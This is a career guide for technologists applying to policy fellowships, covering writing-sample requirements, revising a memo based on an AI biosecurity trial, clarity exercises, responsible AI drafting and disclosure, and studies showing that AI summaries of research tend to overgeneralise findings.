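TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo, and the first reviewers do not see their names. One criterion is "tech-translation", the ability to explain technical ideas to people without technical training. Applicants may list their published papers on a CV but should not send them, because staff would not have time to read them all. Applications next open in summer 2027.

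The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) gave semi-finalists for its policy fellowships a week to write a one-page memo on a topic from a set list, according to a fellow's account in AAAS's *The STPF Application*. 80,000 Hours says applicants also had to present their memo in a video interview. The fellow addressed the memo to Francis Collins as director of the National Institutes of Health, a post he left in 2021, so applicants should check whether the rules have changed. Once in the job, the fellow sometimes had only 30 minutes to write a page.

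Horizon, which places people with expertise in emerging technology in policy jobs, relies on a test. Applicants to its 2025 Career Accelerator wrote answers of up to 200 words and then took a paid test of three hours or less, according to the jobs site PCDN. An Opportunity Desk listing for an earlier Horizon fellowship said that graders would not know whose work they were reading. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) explains that Horizon also teaches memo writing to the people it selects. An applicant's memo therefore probably does not have to look professional.

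Other employers give applicants more choice. The American Political Science Association's *Prospective Fellow Resources* asks for one single-authored sample. For think tanks, Penn Career Services' *Writing Samples* suggests three to five double-spaced pages, which could be a memo, a position paper or a labelled excerpt from a longer piece. Tufts University's *Writing Samples* advises matching the sample to the kind of writing the job involves.

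In Britain, a written assessment for a junior think-tank job can count for at least as much as the CV, according to Smart Thinking. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government gives applicants 1,200 words to set out their proposals in a policy essay. In *How to write an effective reflective policy essay*, the school asks them to cover alternatives, costs and barriers to implementation. Someone with a one-page memo and a longer piece of about 1,000 words could adapt them to most of these requests.

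### Turning a technical paper into a sample

An applicant might base a sample on the Active Site trial, which tested whether AI helped beginners in a wet lab. The paper reports a result, so the applicant first has to find a decision that the result affects. One possibility is whether Congress should pay for more trials. The reader could be Senator Hale's invented assistant, Dana Reyes, who would decide whether to recommend a budget request.

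The applicant can then cut most of the methods, including the statistical models and the count of intermediate steps. Reyes needs to know who took part, what the researchers compared and when. The applicant also has to add who would run the new trials, what they would cost and why someone might oppose them, none of which is in the paper. A writing sample may end up online, so it needs the same check for hazardous detail as any other memo.

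A first attempt at the opening might read:

> "Large language models (LLMs) are becoming more capable in the life sciences, which raises biosecurity concerns. In a recent randomised trial of 153 people, 5.2% of the LLM group completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the control group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), although Bayesian modelling suggests an uplift of about 1.4-fold from LLMs. Regular evaluation of how much LLMs help novices is therefore essential, and policymakers should fund it."

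After revision:

> "Senator Hale should request $2 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, to run an annual trial of whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory. In the largest public trial, in 2025, beginners with AI completed a set of virus-production tasks about as often as beginners with only the internet, but so few succeeded that the trial could have missed a real advantage. That trial cost $1.9 million. Newer AI models will appear before each trial ends, but yearly results would show whether AI is helping beginners more over time."

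The scores below run from 0 (no) to 2 (yes).

| Question | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Do the first two sentences contain the request? | 0 | 2 |
| Does the request name someone with the power to act? | 0 | 2 |
| Can the reader tell who took part, what the comparison was and when? | 1 | 2 |
| Would each claim keep its limit if someone copied that sentence alone? | 0 | 2 |
| Does it give the cost? | 0 | 2 |
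| Does it answer the strongest objection? | 0 | 2 |
| Could a non-specialist explain every term? | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **13** |

Every number in the first version matches the paper, but the paragraph would still fail as a memo. The revised version loses a point because "virus-production tasks" does not make clear that the virus was harmless. Two people might score the same paragraph slightly differently, and a total of 13 does not mean the argument is sound. This argument has a serious flaw, which is easier to find by talking to people.

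### Practice that exposes errors

The applicant gives the paragraph to a friend outside the field, takes the page away and asks what it was about. The friend answers, "They want $2 million a year to find out whether AI is getting better at helping beginners." That is a fair reading, so the writing is clear.

The applicant then repeats the friend's sentence to a trial designer, who says that $2 million would not achieve this. It would pay for another trial of about 150 people, which would probably miss even a doubling of the success rate, just as the first would have. A trial would need roughly 640 people, about four times as many, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The applicant can ask for more money or, more easily, promise less by ending the paragraph with "yearly results would reveal a large improvement, though not a modest one".

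An expert who read only the original paragraph might have missed the problem, because experts tend to fill in limits they already know. The friend's version contained only what the paragraph conveyed.

A third exercise is to explain the memo aloud in two minutes, without notes, and record it. Speakers often stop to add "what I mean is", and the words that follow usually belong in the memo. If the speaker makes the memo's request only in the last 20 seconds, it probably comes too late in the memo as well.

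None of the five trials with policymakers tested these exercises as a way to improve writing. In the nutrition trial, some readers restated the brief's main point as its opposite, so asking for a restatement can reveal a misunderstanding. Doctors use a similar check called teach-back, asking patients to repeat instructions in their own words. However, a patient learning to take a medicine is in a different situation from an assistant reading a memo.

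There is better evidence that writers cannot judge their own clarity. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and AI models interpreted sweeping statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A scientist may read that as an average over many patients, while someone else takes it to apply to every patient.

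Another study shows why the expert is needed as well as the friend. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers trained in other sciences preferred AI-simplified summaries to the originals for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But replacing technical terms with everyday ones sometimes made the text less precise, so experts edited the summaries afterwards. The study measured readers' preferences, not whether they understood the text correctly.

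An applicant can practise for a timed test by writing one page about an unfamiliar paper in three hours and then scoring the result. A 30-minute version is also worth trying, since the job may require work at that speed.

### Drafting with AI

AI can save a writer time. *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which medical writers spent an average of more than 165 minutes on a plain-language summary, and AI cut drafting time by over 40 percent, or roughly an hour. In some settings, the AI summaries were as readable and informative as human-written ones.

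A policy brief also has to select evidence and recommend something, which seems to be harder for AI. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 AI models on tasks drawn partly from 85 policy briefs that scientists had written about their own papers. In examples that experts reviewed, AI drafts left out central findings, invented numbers or causal claims, used language too technical or wordy for officials, and made vague recommendations. Even the stronger models still had substantial room to improve. The study has limits, since an AI model scored the drafts and the briefs came mostly from journals on energy, climate and cities. Companies have also released better models since then, so these faults may be rarer now, but they are still worth checking for. Vague recommendations are especially easy to miss because they sound sensible.

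A writer can avoid much of this by choosing the reader, the decision and the request before opening a chatbot. AI is then useful for shortening paragraphs, finding jargon and suggesting objections. The writer still has to check every number against the original paper. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends that a named person be accountable for any policy work that AI contributed to. It also warns that AI services may store what users enter or train future models on it. Dr Okafor, the invented researcher who tested screening software, should therefore not paste her unpublished method into a public chatbot to fix the grammar.

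Fourie and colleagues want writers to disclose more as AI moves from correcting the language to contributing to the substance. Their own disclosure is a useful model. They state that AI helped collect and synthesise sources, criticise the document, draft a table and edit the text, and that they verified all the facts themselves.

### Whose work a sample is

Fourie and colleagues also argue that using AI without disclosing it is not plagiarism, because the writer has not taken another person's work. Even if that is true, selectors read a writing sample to predict what the applicant will write at work, and they can learn little about that from a page that AI mostly wrote.

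Programmes set different limits. TechCongress does not forbid AI but reminds applicants that everyone has the same models. Its programme manager, Khan, thinks AI can help people brainstorm and edit, particularly for the policy memo, but says it is noticeable when AI has written large parts of an essay (*11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*). Selectors may notice some cases, but they cannot know how many they miss. Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a graduate scholarship at Stanford, is stricter. Its *Policy on AI Use* allows AI for brainstorming, organising early ideas and minor corrections, and requires everything submitted to reflect the applicant's own thinking and voice.

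If the rules are unclear, as they may be when a programme asks only for a "sole-authored" sample, the applicant should ask. It is safest to write the first full draft without AI, keep it, and add a line about any help received. Georgetown Law's *Writing Samples for Public Interest Positions* (2025) warns that employers may ask about a sample at interview and advises that the sample should accurately reflect the applicant's writing. An applicant who could not produce a similar page in a three-hour test has probably had too much help, whether from AI or a supervisor.

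### When an office uses AI to summarise a memo

Congressional staff and civil servants can use AI to summarise the documents they receive. The House of Representatives adopted an AI policy for its offices in September 2024, and the British government's AI Playbook of February 2025 asks civil servants to keep meaningful human control over AI. Individual offices may add their own rules. *Generative AI Use Policy*, a template for congressional offices, recommends AI for summarising public documents and reports but prohibits entering private emails or unpublished draft bills. Under those rules, a staff member could give a chatbot a published policy brief but perhaps not a memo that arrived by email. The template is a starting point, and it advises offices to check the latest House or Senate guidance. Writers will rarely know whether a particular reader uses AI this way, so it is sensible to prepare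 every document for an AI summary.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the most detailed study of what such summaries lose. It compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts and articles, checking for three changes: dropping a limit on who or what a claim covered, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. In one example, an abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a type of irregular heartbeat, and the AI summary stated that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. The same change would turn the Active Site result into "AI does not help beginners", which the trial did not show.

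When simply asked to summarise 100 medical abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened the original claim in 14 percent of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48 percent and LLaMA 3.3 in 71 percent. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies often increased the rate. DeepSeek's rose from 29 to 67 percent, although Claude's fell to 8 percent. A staff assistant who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may therefore trust the summary more than they should.

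Two of the study's figures need careful quoting because they are odds ratios, which don't show how many times more often broad claims appeared. The paper reports that LLaMA's summaries were "39 times" likelier than the abstracts to contain a broad claim. But in the simple test on medical abstracts, 89 of LLaMA's 100 summaries contained one, compared with 20 of the abstracts, or about four and a half times as many. The other figure is in the paper's own abstract, which describes AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to generalise.

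Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but advises caution about its conclusions. The study counted a change of tense as an error even if it would not have misled anyone. Medical experts also wrote the human summaries for other experts, and a legislative assistant with ten minutes might do no better than the AI. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models available up to March 2025, so their percentages should not be applied to the models offices use in late 2026.

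AI may also start from a version of the research that is already too confident. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an AI model rate how strongly some 14,000 papers stated their main result in different sections. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts. An AI system that can read only the abstract would miss those doubts. Thelwall used one model and papers from one publisher, and did not judge whether the strength of the wording was justified.

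Checking a summary for false statements may not catch a missing caveat, because everything left in the summary may be true. Automatic checks can have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines an AI checker for medical notes that was instructed not to treat missing information as an error. Methods for checking political text are at an early stage. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) offers only a proof of concept for testing whether summaries of European Parliament debates preserve the arguments.

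These studies are a further reason to put a caveat inside the claim, and to do so near the start of the document. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend reporting results in the past tense, and a date and a description of the participants make the limits harder to drop:

> Easy to broaden: "AI does not significantly improve laboratory performance among novices. Limitations are discussed below."

> This version is harder to turn into a broader claim: "In a small 2025 trial, beginners with AI finished about as often as beginners without it, and the trial could have missed a real advantage."

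The writer should also state the recommendation separately, so that neither an assistant nor a chatbot has to infer it from the finding. None of these studies tested whether moving a caveat protects it, but the change takes no extra effort and helps human readers too.

If a document contains nothing confidential, the writer can test how chatbots summarize it before sending it. Dr Okafor could ask two or three chatbots for a two-sentence summary of her memo, several times each because the answers vary, and check whether the summaries include the words "federally funded". If they keep leaving those words out, she should rewrite the opening, because the senator could read a summary that says the White House already requires screening for everyone.
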